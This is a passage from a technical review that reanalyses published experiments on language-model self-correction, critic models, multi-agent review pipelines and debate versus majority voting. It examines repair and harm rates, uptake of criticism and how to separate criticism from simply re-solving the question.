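| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |

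The two Phi-4 rows illustrate the formula. The model corrected about the same share of its errors on both tasks and spoiled a slightly smaller share of its right answers on GSM8K. Its starting accuracy explains why it still lost a little on GSM8K, where it started at 92.5%, but gained 7.3 points on the other task, where it started at 64.2%. Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain in the table even though it spoiled nearly a fifth of its right answers.

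Some of these repairs may have little to do with review. About half of Phi-4's first attempts on GSM8K hit a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens before they finished, so a second pass may just have completed the work. Llama's starting score of 17.4% is also very low for problems on which GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in 2023, probably because the first prompt left Llama little room to reason.

Zhang also tried five review instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, keeping the first answers the same. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while prompts that pressed the model to change its answer turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

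One remedy is a gate, a small classifier that predicts from the first answer whether a revision is worth requesting. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while gated revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate eliminated that entire gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every gate was tested on questions separate from those used to build it.

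*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that self-correction improved on ordinary prompting, most consistently on tasks where answers are easy to verify, though some stronger models gained little. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that self-correction "breaks more than it fixes" when the model decides whether to continue, because the model fails to recognise right answers and eventually changes them. The two findings are compatible if easy verification helps mainly by reducing how often models change right answers to wrong ones.

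*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models can write useful critiques of their own solutions. The researchers gave the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 30 competition problems from AIME 2024 and prompted each model to critique every step of its solution, declare the solution right or wrong, and improve it if wrong. They report informative critiques in 0% of cases for the smaller model and 8.5% for the larger. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 57.1% to 58.7% for the smaller model and from 72.1% to 72.9% for the larger.

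"Informative" seems to have meant only that the model tried to judge its earlier answer, though the appendix states the reverse, apparently by mistake. So the experiment mostly shows that these models didn't follow an instruction to critique, and it provides much weaker evidence about the quality of the critiques they could write.

Xu and colleagues then trained both models on 1,730 examples, many of which included critiques by larger models that had been told whether the answer was right. Each trained model critiques a summary of its solution, stops if it judges the answer right, and otherwise tries again. The smaller model scored 57.3% on AIME 2024 before critique, 62.7% after one round and about 66% after three. Training alone raised the larger model's score from 72.1% to 77.7%, one round of critique added only 2.1 points, and further rounds added nothing.

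The smaller model's gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder to interpret. One round of critique raised its score from 33.3% to 43.4%, but the untrained version had scored 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options. Many of its answers may have been unfinished or badly formatted, and a second pass can fix that without finding any reasoning errors. On AIME 2024, three rounds of critique raised the average output from 13,500 to 24,900 tokens per problem, and the baselines don't include a majority vote with the same budget.

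### Answer changes that end wrong

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) proposes a single explanation for why review steps often disappoint. It argues that models reject bad answers but usually replace them with other bad ones.

The study tested five models: gpt-4.1, its smaller version gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.2-1B. The questions came from GSM8K, the harder part of MATH, GPQA Diamond and AIME, though not every model was tested on every set. In the debate condition, three copies of a model had four chances to revise their answers. In the self-review condition, one copy answered and then reviewed its answer once. Each main set-up was run three times. Gemini's thinking mode was off, so the results don't show how it performs as a reasoning model.

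Nilayam and colleagues count a "detection" whenever an answer changes from one round to the next. This measures uptake and doesn't show whether the model had found an error. They acknowledge that a change can also come from chance, formatting or solving the problem again. During debate, the share of answers that changed at each step ranged from 1.3% for Gemini on MATH to 21% for gpt-4.1 on AIME. In the 14 set-ups they analysed, between 53% and 94% of changes ended in a wrong answer. They infer that more agents, rounds or review passes cannot raise expected accuracy unless a smaller share of changes end in wrong answers.

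Criticism improves accuracy when it corrects more answers than it spoils. The share of changes that end wrong is a poor measure of this because it also counts wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers. Those replacements don't lower accuracy, although they use computation and can affect a later vote. In the debate results, this share tracks accuracy only loosely.

| Model and questions | Answer changes | Share ending wrong | Accuracy, first to last round |
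|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 426 | 94% | 42.0% → 33.0% |
| gpt-4.1, AIME | 431 | 84% | 36.7% → 45.2% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, MATH | 1,251 | 80% | 67.4% → 66.2% |
| gpt-4.1, MATH | 848 | 79% | 75.9% → 74.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH | 294 | 73% | 80.2% → 80.6% |
| gpt-4.1, GPQA | 586 | 67% | 66.4% → 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH | 115 | 64% | 79.4% → 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | 116 | 53% | 68.6% → 74.1% |

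On AIME, gpt-4.1 changed 431 answers. Of the new answers, 363 were wrong and 68 were right, yet it finished with 46 more right answers out of 540, a gain of 8.5 percentage points. Most of the 363 wrong answers must have replaced answers that were already wrong.

Changes that turn right answers wrong do matter in other cases, and more than Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge. They state that fewer than 2% of changes start from a right answer, which for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K would be at most eight of 426. Since 27 of the model's changes ended in a right answer, its accuracy should then have risen. Instead, it lost a net 81 right answers out of 900, so it must have lost about 108 before counting the 27 it gained.

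The published rates imply that the scoring program excluded only about 18 of 3,600 transitions for parsing failures, where it finds no answer to read. That is too few to account for all the missing losses, so at least 90 of the changes, or 21%, must have started from right answers. The 9-point fall came mainly from right-to-wrong changes, which the classification counts together with wrong-to-wrong changes.

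The same arithmetic applies to gpt-4.1's self-review on GPQA, where 43 of 126 changes ended in right answers but accuracy fell by two points. At least 43 changes must therefore have started from right answers. Adding those from the Llama debate brings the total to at least 133 of the 4,587 changes across all 14 set-ups. That is 2.9%, so the 2% claim fails even as an average over the whole experiment.

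Parsing seems to explain much of Gemini's gain in the GPQA debate. Gemini finished with 97 more right answers than it started with, but only 54 of its changes ended in a right answer, so at least 43 of the extra right answers must have come from cases where the program could not read an earlier answer. A debate round is useful if it gets a model to state its answer in a readable form, but this isn't evidence of good criticism.

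Despite all this, a changed answer usually remains wrong, so a critic isn't necessarily useful just because models often act on its feedback. Judging a critic requires separate counts of the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it spoils.

### Repair and harm at each stage

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) recorded whether the answer was right after each step of a three-stage pipeline. A Planner proposes an answer, an Executor solves the question after seeing that answer, and a Critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4 in its tables) filled the roles in eight arrangements. The questions were multiple-choice and covered programming, logic and standardised exams.

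Barrak's published repair and harm rates are shares of all questions, so they depend on how many errors reached each model. Claude had by far the highest repair rate as Executor, at 10%, but in one of its three arrangements it followed GPT-4o, which made the most errors as Planner. Gemini as Executor never followed GPT-4o, and its repair rate was 1.3%.

The rates match the counts for the exam questions, which come from a benchmark called AGIEval, and those counts allow a fairer calculation. Over all eight arrangements, the Planners got 1,727 of 2,104 answers right. The Executors repaired 101 of the 377 wrong answers and harmed 11 of the right ones. The Critics then received 1,817 right answers and 287 wrong ones, and they repaired 78 and harmed 19. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.4% after the Executors and to 89.2% after the Critics. The Critics' repair rate was 27% and their harm rate was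 1%, well above the ratio of about 6 to 1 needed to break even at 86.4% accuracy.

The ratio of corrected to spoiled answers varied by Critic. GPT-4o corrected 41 answers and spoiled seven, and Gemini corrected 21 and spoiled two. Claude, which was Critic in two arrangements rather than three like the others, corrected 16 and spoiled ten. If Claude had reviewed a stronger solver's answers and kept the same rates, it could easily have spoiled more than it corrected.

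The Executors also repaired 27% of the wrong answers they received, although their job was to solve the question, not to criticize answers. So the Critics' repairs may come more from another attempt at the question than from criticism.

Much of the pipelines' apparent advantage over single models arose before a second model was involved. Claude alone answered 58.2% of AGIEval questions correctly, but 86.6% of its answers as Planner were right. Something in the pipeline's set-up, perhaps the prompt or the required answer format, must account for that difference. The best arrangement used Gemini in all three roles and scored 93.5%, compared with 92.4% for Gemini alone. It gained three questions out of 263 and used three model calls per question instead of one.

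## Whether the solver acts on correct criticism

A critic can find a real error without changing the final answer, because the solver may ignore the objection or the pipeline's rules may let the old answer go forward anyway. Repairing a wrong answer through criticism takes three steps: detection, uptake and a right replacement. If d is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, u the share of those that then change, and s the share of the changed answers that end up right, then:

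share of wrong answers repaired = d · u · s

Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers, the solver changes half of those flagged answers, and a third of those changes produce a right answer. Criticism then corrects about 13% of wrong answers. If the critic flagged every wrong answer, that share would rise only to 17%. If the solver instead changed every flagged answer, the share would double to 27%, provided the extra changes succeeded as often.

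### Four protocols on olympiad problems

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured these steps on 4,181 competition problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark with ten difficulty tiers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b filled every role in the four protocols, which differed in how they arranged the calls to it.

The one-shot solver answers once. The single-agent solver may submit up to three answers, with feedback after each failure. In the reviewer pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back, for up to two rounds before each submission. In broadcast, three peers discuss a shared candidate answer and submit it only if all three approve. The reviewer pipeline and broadcast also allow up to three submissions. After a failed submission, an evaluator that has the reference answer reports the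 failure and may add a hint that doesn't reveal the answer.

| Protocol | Right on first submission | Right by last submission | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| Single-agent iterative | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
| Reviewer pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Broadcast | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

First-submission accuracy is more relevant than final accuracy to a deployed system, which has no evaluator with reference answers. The single-agent solver gained 21 points from retries without a critic, which shows how much the evaluator's feedback helps. On first submissions, the reviewer pipeline led the single-agent solver by 15 points and broadcast led it by 21. Collaboration helped mostly on hard problems, adding 10 to 20 points to final accuracy on tiers 6 to 9 but at most about two on tiers 1 and 2.

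Even the reviewer pipeline's 72.8% may be partly due to the evaluator. The pipeline's success rates imply about 1.46 submissions per problem: one for every problem, a second for the 27.2% that failed, and a third for the 18.4% that failed twice. But the pipeline made 2.19 evaluator calls per problem. The same calculation matches the reported calls for the single-agent solver and broadcast. The extra calls may only have labelled drafts for the analysis, but if any of those verdicts reached the agents, 72.8% does not measure the pipeline's accuracy without an answer key.

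Yang and colleagues don't report a majority vote using the same number of tokens. Broadcast used about 34 times as many tokens as the one-shot solver, and the reviewer pipeline about 22 times as many, so the fair comparisons would be majority votes over about 34 and 22 one-shot answers. Without those comparisons, the experiment can't show that collaboration beats sampling more answers, but it can still show what happens to the criticism within each protocol.

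### Precise objections, few changes

The reviewer pipeline's objections were more often correct than broadcast's, but they had much less effect.

| Measure | Reviewer pipeline | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that concern a wrong answer (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that draw an objection (detection) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Correct objections followed by a changed answer (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
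| Those changes that end in a right answer | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Correct objections followed by a right answer (guided repair) | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms after which the answer stays right | 92.1% | 70.8% |

Guided repair was 5.6 times as high in broadcast as in the reviewer pipeline, because uptake was 2.8 times as high and the changes were 2.0 times as likely to produce a right answer. With broadcast's uptake and its own success rate, the reviewer pipeline would have repaired 14% of the errors that its reviewer flagged, about half of broadcast's figure. The low uptake that Yang and colleagues emphasise therefore explains more of the difference than the lower success rate does.

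Broadcast's uptake is high partly because of its rules. When a peer rejects the shared candidate and proposes another answer, the protocol can replace the candidate with the peer's answer, so no separate solver has to accept the criticism. In the reviewer pipeline, the executor receives criticism in a separate advice field and can leave its answer unchanged.

The paper also reports a neglect rate, the share of wrong drafts that still have the same wrong answer after review. It was 48.8% for the reviewer pipeline and 26.2% for broadcast. The formula counts all wrong drafts, including those that no reviewer flagged, so it overstates how often the solver ignored criticism. Another 40.2% of wrong drafts in the reviewer pipeline and 48.1% in broadcast changed to a different wrong answer.

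High uptake also spoils right answers, because reviewers object to some of them. By a rough count from the published rates, the reviewer pipeline's 5,253 correct objections led to about 270 repairs, and its roughly 850 false alarms spoiled about 70 right answers. Broadcast's 5,214 correct objections led to about 1,490 repairs, and its roughly 2,900 false alarms spoiled about 840 right answers. Broadcast had the larger net gain, but it spoiled one answer for every 1.8 it repaired, compared with one for every four in the reviewer pipeline.

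Later rounds seem to have undone some of this damage. From first draft to submission, broadcast repaired 25.7% of wrong drafts and harmed 6.5% of right ones, for a net gain of 6.7 percentage points. The reviewer pipeline repaired 11.0% and harmed 3.5%, a net gain of 5.8 points. The net gains are close because the pipeline had more errors to repair. The figures imply that 64% of its first drafts were wrong, compared with 41% of broadcast's. If only 41% of the pipeline's first drafts had been wrong, the same repair and harm rates would have produced a net gain of only about 2.5 points.

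Those drafts include retries on problems the system had already failed, so the two pools aren't directly comparable. Still, broadcast's drafts were apparently better before the peers voted on them, perhaps because the protocol polls all three peers and lets them discuss the problem before settling on a candidate. Some of its lead in accuracy therefore probably doesn't come from uptake.

### Rules that leave objections without effect

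In one published trace, the pipeline submitted a wrong answer despite a valid objection from the reviewer. The task was to find the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence bounded, and the correct answer is 1 + 2^−2020. The executor answered 1, even after the reviewer had pointed out a faulty lemma. In the second round, the reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger starting values also work and proposed √(1 + 2^−2019), but the pipeline still submitted 1.

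Yang and colleagues present this as a useful signal that did not make it into the submitted answer. But the second objection came in the last permitted round, and the trace shows no executor step after it, so the solver had no chance to respond. The reviewer's proposed answer was also wrong. The square of 1 + 2^−2020 is 1 + 2^−2019 + 2^−4040, which is slightly more than the square of the reviewer's value. Submitting that value would have counted as acting on the criticism, but the answer would still have been wrong.

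A second rule, which affects retries, is that the reviewer is instructed not to approve any answer once the evaluator has reported a failure. It must then reject correct drafts as well as wrong ones, so the precision and detection figures partly reflect this rule and the evaluator's verdict. Because there are only two rounds, the last draft of a retry presumably goes forward despite an objection the reviewer was required to make. If the uptake figure counts these objections, the round limit and the approval rule account for some of the gap between the protocols.

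### Changing how criticism reaches the solver

The reviewer pipeline and broadcast differ in prompts, memory, discussion and approval rules, so comparing them can't isolate uptake of criticism. Yang and colleagues therefore also changed the reviewer pipeline and reran all 4,181 problems. In one version, the executor had to begin by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. In another, the reviewer's comments appeared in the executor's working context, next to the current answer.

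| Version of the reviewer pipeline | First submission | Last submission | Uptake | Guided repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.8% | 85.2% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Compulsory acknowledgement | 71.0% | 82.5% | 17.5% or 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Criticism in working context | 74.5% | 86.3% | 22.7% or 24.7% | 4.4% |

The paper gives two different uptake figures for each new version, both lower than the original's. Requiring the executor to acknowledge criticism reduced uptake, probably because it could comply by adding a sentence and keeping its answer.

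Placing the criticism in the working context raised final accuracy by 1.1 points over the original pipeline. Yang and colleagues read this as a partial recovery of uptake, but uptake recovered only relative to the acknowledgement version. Uptake and guided repair were both lower than in the original pipeline, so the accuracy gain must have come from somewhere else. The team suggests that the system may have solved or simplified some problems before a useful objection was needed. A further version that allowed more rounds of review reached the same 86.3% accuracy, using 557,000 tokens per problem. Its harm rate after false alarms was 18.3%, compared with 8.3% for the original.

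A smaller replication further weakens the link between uptake and accuracy. It used 835 of the problems, with Google's Gemma 3 27B as solver and reviewer. Broadcast again had lower precision than the reviewer pipeline (72.2% against 88.1%) and much higher uptake (74.2% against 9.2%). Guided repair was also higher in broadcast (17.4% against 0.9%). Yet broadcast got 38.3% of first submissions right, compared with 42.6% for the one-shot solver and 43.4% for the reviewer pipeline. By the last submission, accuracy was 58.7% for broadcast and 65.6% for the reviewer pipeline.

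Fewer than 1% of the reviewer's correct objections led to a repair, so the reviewer is very unlikely to have produced the pipeline's 22-point rise between first and last submission. The evaluator's feedback and the extra attempts are much more likely causes. The experiments support the conclusion that a reviewer's precision is a poor predictor of whether its criticism improves answers, but they don't show that a pipeline would become more accurate if the solver acted on more of that criticism.

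### Solvers that stay wrong after good feedback

A solver may also fail when it receives correct criticism directly. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave solvers up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so the experiment could not test whether feedback leads solvers to change correct answers to wrong ones.

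Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with detailed written feedback, compared with 46.6% when told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every solver levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the feedback successfully. The best models finished 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

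Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the errors that remained after ten attempts by the two Claude versions. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver did not correctly incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The 100% figures carry less weight because they come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, few of which remained unsolved.

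Resistance here includes both ignoring the feedback and trying to follow it without the necessary skill. Both seem to occur. On multiple-choice questions, a solver could find the right answer by eliminating each rejected option, yet the models often kept returning to one or two options. On a multiplication task with unfamiliar hexadecimal rules, no model exceeded 20% accuracy even after ten attempts, which looks more like a lack of skill than ignoring the feedback. Overconfidence doesn't seem to be the cause, since a solver's confidence in its first answer did not predict how much it improved.

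To force a new answer, the researchers drew 25 answers at each retry, discarded any that had already failed, and picked at random from the rest. Accuracy rose somewhat but still fell short of the target. Forcing a new answer raises u in the formula because the answer nearly always changes, but the solver still has to find the right replacement.

### Critics trained on the solver's next attempt

Training a critic to find errors may not be enough if a correct objection can still be useless to the solver. An alternative is to reward the critic when the solver's next attempt succeeds. *RL4F* (2023) did this with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. It trained a small critic to write feedback for GPT-3 without changing GPT-3.

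Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to help a solver revise programs. Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and they trained only the critic. In the first stage, a model wrote critiques after seeing the results of running the program, and the critic learned to imitate those critiques without seeing the results. In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of the same draft, and the solver revised the draft once for each critique. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

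Training then used each critique's reward relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight critiques lead to a passing program, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage of about +1.7, and the other six get about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the group provides no signal, so training concentrates on drafts for which the wording of the critique affects whether the program passes. A critique that breaks a working program gets a lower advantage than those that leave it working.

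The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, after one revision by Qwen2.5-Coder. The critics had no access to test results at this point. The repaired and spoiled columns must be shares of all problems for the accuracies to add up, although Xie and colleagues describe them as shares of the initially wrong and initially right programs.

| Critic | Accuracy | Repaired | Spoiled |
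|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| Qwen after imitation stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Qwen after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The fully trained critic repaired slightly fewer programs than GPT-4o did, but it left more programs working overall because it broke fewer. Only 7.88% of the drafts worked initially. GPT-4o's criticism broke about a quarter of those, and the trained critic's broke about a tenth.

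The two training stages also show that better detection does not necessarily lead to better revisions. The imitation stage made the critic much better at telling working programs from faulty ones, raising its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 61.2 to 68.6, but accuracy after revision was no higher than with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then raised F1 only to 69.1, while accuracy rose from 8.36% to 11.76%. The second stage therefore mainly improved how the critic's feedback affected the next draft.

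Five rounds of criticism roughly doubled accuracy, to 16.24%. One round produced smaller gains on other benchmarks, raising the same solver's accuracy from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+, which has easier ones.

The benefits of training a critic with one solver carried over only partly to another. With GPT-4o as the solver, one round of criticism from the trained critic raised CodeContests accuracy from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's criticism of its own programs raised it to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.3% to 33.4%, but the untrained Qwen critic raised it to 35.4%. Xie and colleagues describe the trained critic as evidence that a weaker model can guide a stronger one, but in single-round tests that evidence comes mainly from CodeContests.

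The critic also gets the same reward whether the solver fixes a flaw that the critic found or follows a new solution that the critic wrote into its suggestions. Programs revised with the trained critic had a mean similarity to their drafts of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for self-critiqued programs. The lower similarity could mean deeper corrections or more rewriting from scratch.

Later methods add conditions to this reward. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards the critic both for judging the solution correctly and for the success of the refined answer, and *Critique-RL* (2025) trains both abilities in two stages. *ProCrit* (2026), which covers sarcasm detection in posts with images, treats feedback that produces no observable improvement as neutral, so that the critic doesn't learn to write generic advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) comes closest to rewarding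 every step from criticism to improvement, because a critique earns credit only if it identifies a real weakness, the solver follows it, and the revision improves the aspect it addressed.

A critic can also become outdated as its solver improves. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that a frozen critic became less useful because the solver's typical failures changed. The paper's method updates both models together.

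*ReCrit* (2026) instead trains the solver's response to criticism. The solver answers a scientific question, receives feedback that opposes, supports or is neutral toward its answer, and answers again. A reward based only on the second answer would be the same for a solver that stayed wrong and one that abandoned a right answer. ReCrit scores the four possible transitions between right and wrong separately, so the solver can learn to accept valid objections without accepting every invalid one.

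## Separating criticism from a second attempt at the question

Counts of repairs and harms can't distinguish criticism from re-solving, in which the second model answers without using the draft. A second model that ignores every draft, answers 90% of questions correctly, and makes errors unrelated to the solver's will seem to repair 90% of the solver's wrong answers and spoil 10% of its right ones. If the solver is right 60% of the time, accuracy rises by 30 points without any criticism. To credit the gain to criticism, an experimenter has to know what the second model would have answered without the draft.

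### Four conditions

Ning and colleagues measured this with two pairs of models. In the first pair, Gemini Flash Lite writes a draft and the stronger GPT-5-mini reviews it. In the second, GPT-4o-mini writes and the stronger Gemini Flash reviews. They recorded accuracy in four conditions:

- x₁: the weaker model answers alone.
- x₂: the stronger model reviews the weaker model's draft and gives its own answer.
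- x₃: the stronger model answers alone, with the same prompt as in x₁.
- x₄: the stronger model reviews an empty draft, with the same prompt as in x₂.

For multiple-choice questions, the empty draft follows the format of a real one but contains two generic reasons and an arbitrary answer letter. For programming problems, it is a valid Python stub that does nothing.

The gain from review is x₂ − x₁. Subtracting and adding x₄ and x₃ splits it into three parts:

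x₂ − x₁ = (x₂ − x₄) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₃ − x₁)

The content effect, x₂ − x₄, is what the real draft adds over an empty one. The scaffold effect, x₄ − x₃, is what the review prompt and the form of a draft add. The re-solving effect, x₃ − x₁, is how much better the stronger model does by itself. The three effects always sum to the total gain, but each can change with the task and the models.

The table gives accuracy in per cent and effects in percentage points. It covers 198 questions from GPQA, 451 expert-level questions in many fields from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), and 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

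| Questions, reviewer | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Content | Scaffold | Re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | +4.5 | −1.5 | +14.6 |
| GPQA, Gemini Flash | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | −3.0 | +0.5 | +56.6 |
| HLE, GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 | +1.8 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| HLE, Gemini Flash | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 | −2.4 | −1.8 | +30.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 | −3.1 | +25.9 | +10.5 |
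| LiveCodeBench, Gemini Flash | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | −7.9 | +42.9 | +14.6 |

### Multiple-choice questions

In the first GPQA pair, review raised accuracy by 17.7 points, and GPT-5-mini would have achieved 14.6 points of that gain without seeing a draft. The draft's content had an estimated effect of 4.5 points, which is not statistically significant. But with only 198 questions, a rough 95% interval runs from about zero to nine points, so the draft may have helped somewhat.

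In the second pair, review raised accuracy from 33.3% to 87.4%, but Gemini Flash scored 89.9% by answering the questions directly, with one model call instead of the pipeline's two. The 2.5-point difference is five questions, which could easily be chance. On HLE, the direct answers were ahead by 19 questions. Across the two sets, there were 100 questions that only one of the two methods got right, and the direct answer was the right one on 62 of them.

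The published counts for each question also show that repair and harm rates can be misleading here. As a reviewer on GPQA, Gemini Flash repaired 110 of 132 wrong drafts and harmed three of 66 right ones, which is excellent by the standards of most self-correction experiments. But when it answered without seeing the drafts, it got 114 of the same 132 questions right and two of the other 66 wrong.

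### Programming problems

On LiveCodeBench, both reviewers did significantly better with an empty stub than with the weaker model's program, and almost all of the harm came from programs that failed the tests. In the second pair, 754 drafts failed. On those problems, showing Gemini Flash the real draft instead of the stub gained 44 correct programs and lost 125. On the 300 problems with a working draft, it gained none and lost two. For GPT-5-mini, the content effect was −0.6 points on easy problems, −3.4 on medium ones and −5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviewer anchors on the draft and keeps its brittle parsing and structure when starting again would have worked better.

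Gemini Flash's accuracy doubled, from 43.1% to 86.0%, when it was given an empty stub to review, although the stub contains nothing about how to solve the problem. Ning and colleagues think that the stub prompts the model to write a complete, runnable program that handles input and output properly. If so, many of the direct answers failed because they weren't runnable or mishandled input and output, and their algorithms may have been correct. x₄ differs from x₃ in both the stub and the instruction to review, so the design can't show which of them made the difference. The function name in the stub seems not to matter, since accuracy with stubs that lacked it was 86.4% and 85.1% in the two pairs, almost as high as with the originals.

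Ning and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that two-stage prompting remains useful for code. The stub is a fixed template, so x₄ needs only one model call and no solver, yet it beat the two-model pipeline in both pairs. x₄ is also probably a better measure than x₃ of what the stronger model can do unaided. By that measure, the whole gain on programming problems comes from the reviewer's own ability, as it does on the multiple-choice questions, and the draft takes away three to eight points.

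### Strong drafts and weak reviewers

Ning and colleagues then swapped the roles. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 57.6% when it reviewed Gemini Flash's drafts and 30.8% with an empty draft, a content effect of 26.8 points. Gemini Flash Lite gained 14.6 points from GPT-5-mini's drafts. On programming problems, the content effects were 25.1 and 3.2 points, respectively. So a good enough draft can give the reviewer useful information. On HLE, where only 18% of GPT-5-mini's drafts were right, the drafts had no significant effect on Gemini Flash Lite.

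These numbers show that the draft helped the reviewer, but not that review improved the pipeline's accuracy. On GPQA, 89.9% of Gemini Flash's drafts were correct before GPT-4o-mini reviewed them, and review lowered accuracy by 32 points. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini's review raised Gemini Flash's accuracy from 43.7% to 51.6%, still far below the 86.0% that Gemini Flash reached with a stub and no second model.

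The multiple-choice content effects may be slightly too high because the empty draft contains an arbitrary answer letter, which is wrong about three times in four. Both weaker models scored slightly lower on GPQA with the empty draft than with no draft, though neither difference is significant. Scores also vary by chance. GPT-5-mini answered the LiveCodeBench problems directly, with the same prompt, in both role arrangements and scored 61.1% in one and 59.5% in the other.

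In all of these conditions, the reviewer writes the final answer. For multiple-choice questions, the required format is two short reasons and a letter, which leaves no room for criticism. The experiment therefore shows how much a draft helps a model that rewrites it, as the second model does in Microsoft's Critique arrangement. It doesn't test whether a written objection helps the solver that receives it.

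### Debate compared with a vote

Debate lets models revise their answers after reading each other's arguments, but the majority vote at the end can improve accuracy by itself. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by comparing a majority vote over the models' first answers with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. They used five copies of the same model on seven benchmarks.

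Voting accounted for most of the gain. A single Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, while a vote over five copies averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate scored lower than the vote even though two rounds with five agents take 15 answers, three times as many as the vote. With larger models, the two methods scored nearly the same. The best debate among copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 94.3%. One round of debate among three copies of GPT-4 scored within a point of the vote on all four benchmarks tested.

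Qwen2.5-7B's result depends heavily on two benchmarks with numerical answers. The vote beat the best debate method 99.0% to 76.0% on simple arithmetic and 94.0% to 88.7% on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, which are multiple-choice, the same debate method averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote still led by about 1.5 points on those five.

The method used to extract final answers can reverse the comparison between debate and voting. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction method from an earlier debate paper, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0%. When they told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored five points lower than voting. Some early evidence for debate may therefore come from answers being easier to extract in later rounds.

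### Agents that only count answers

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which debate doesn't move agents towards the truth on average. Each agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

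Suppose five identical agents each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in a round will be right. Adding the answers to each agent's weights gives expected new weights of 6 and 4, so its expected belief in the right answer is still 60%. A round with five right answers raises the belief to 80% and a round with none lowers it to 30%, but these changes cancel out on average. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

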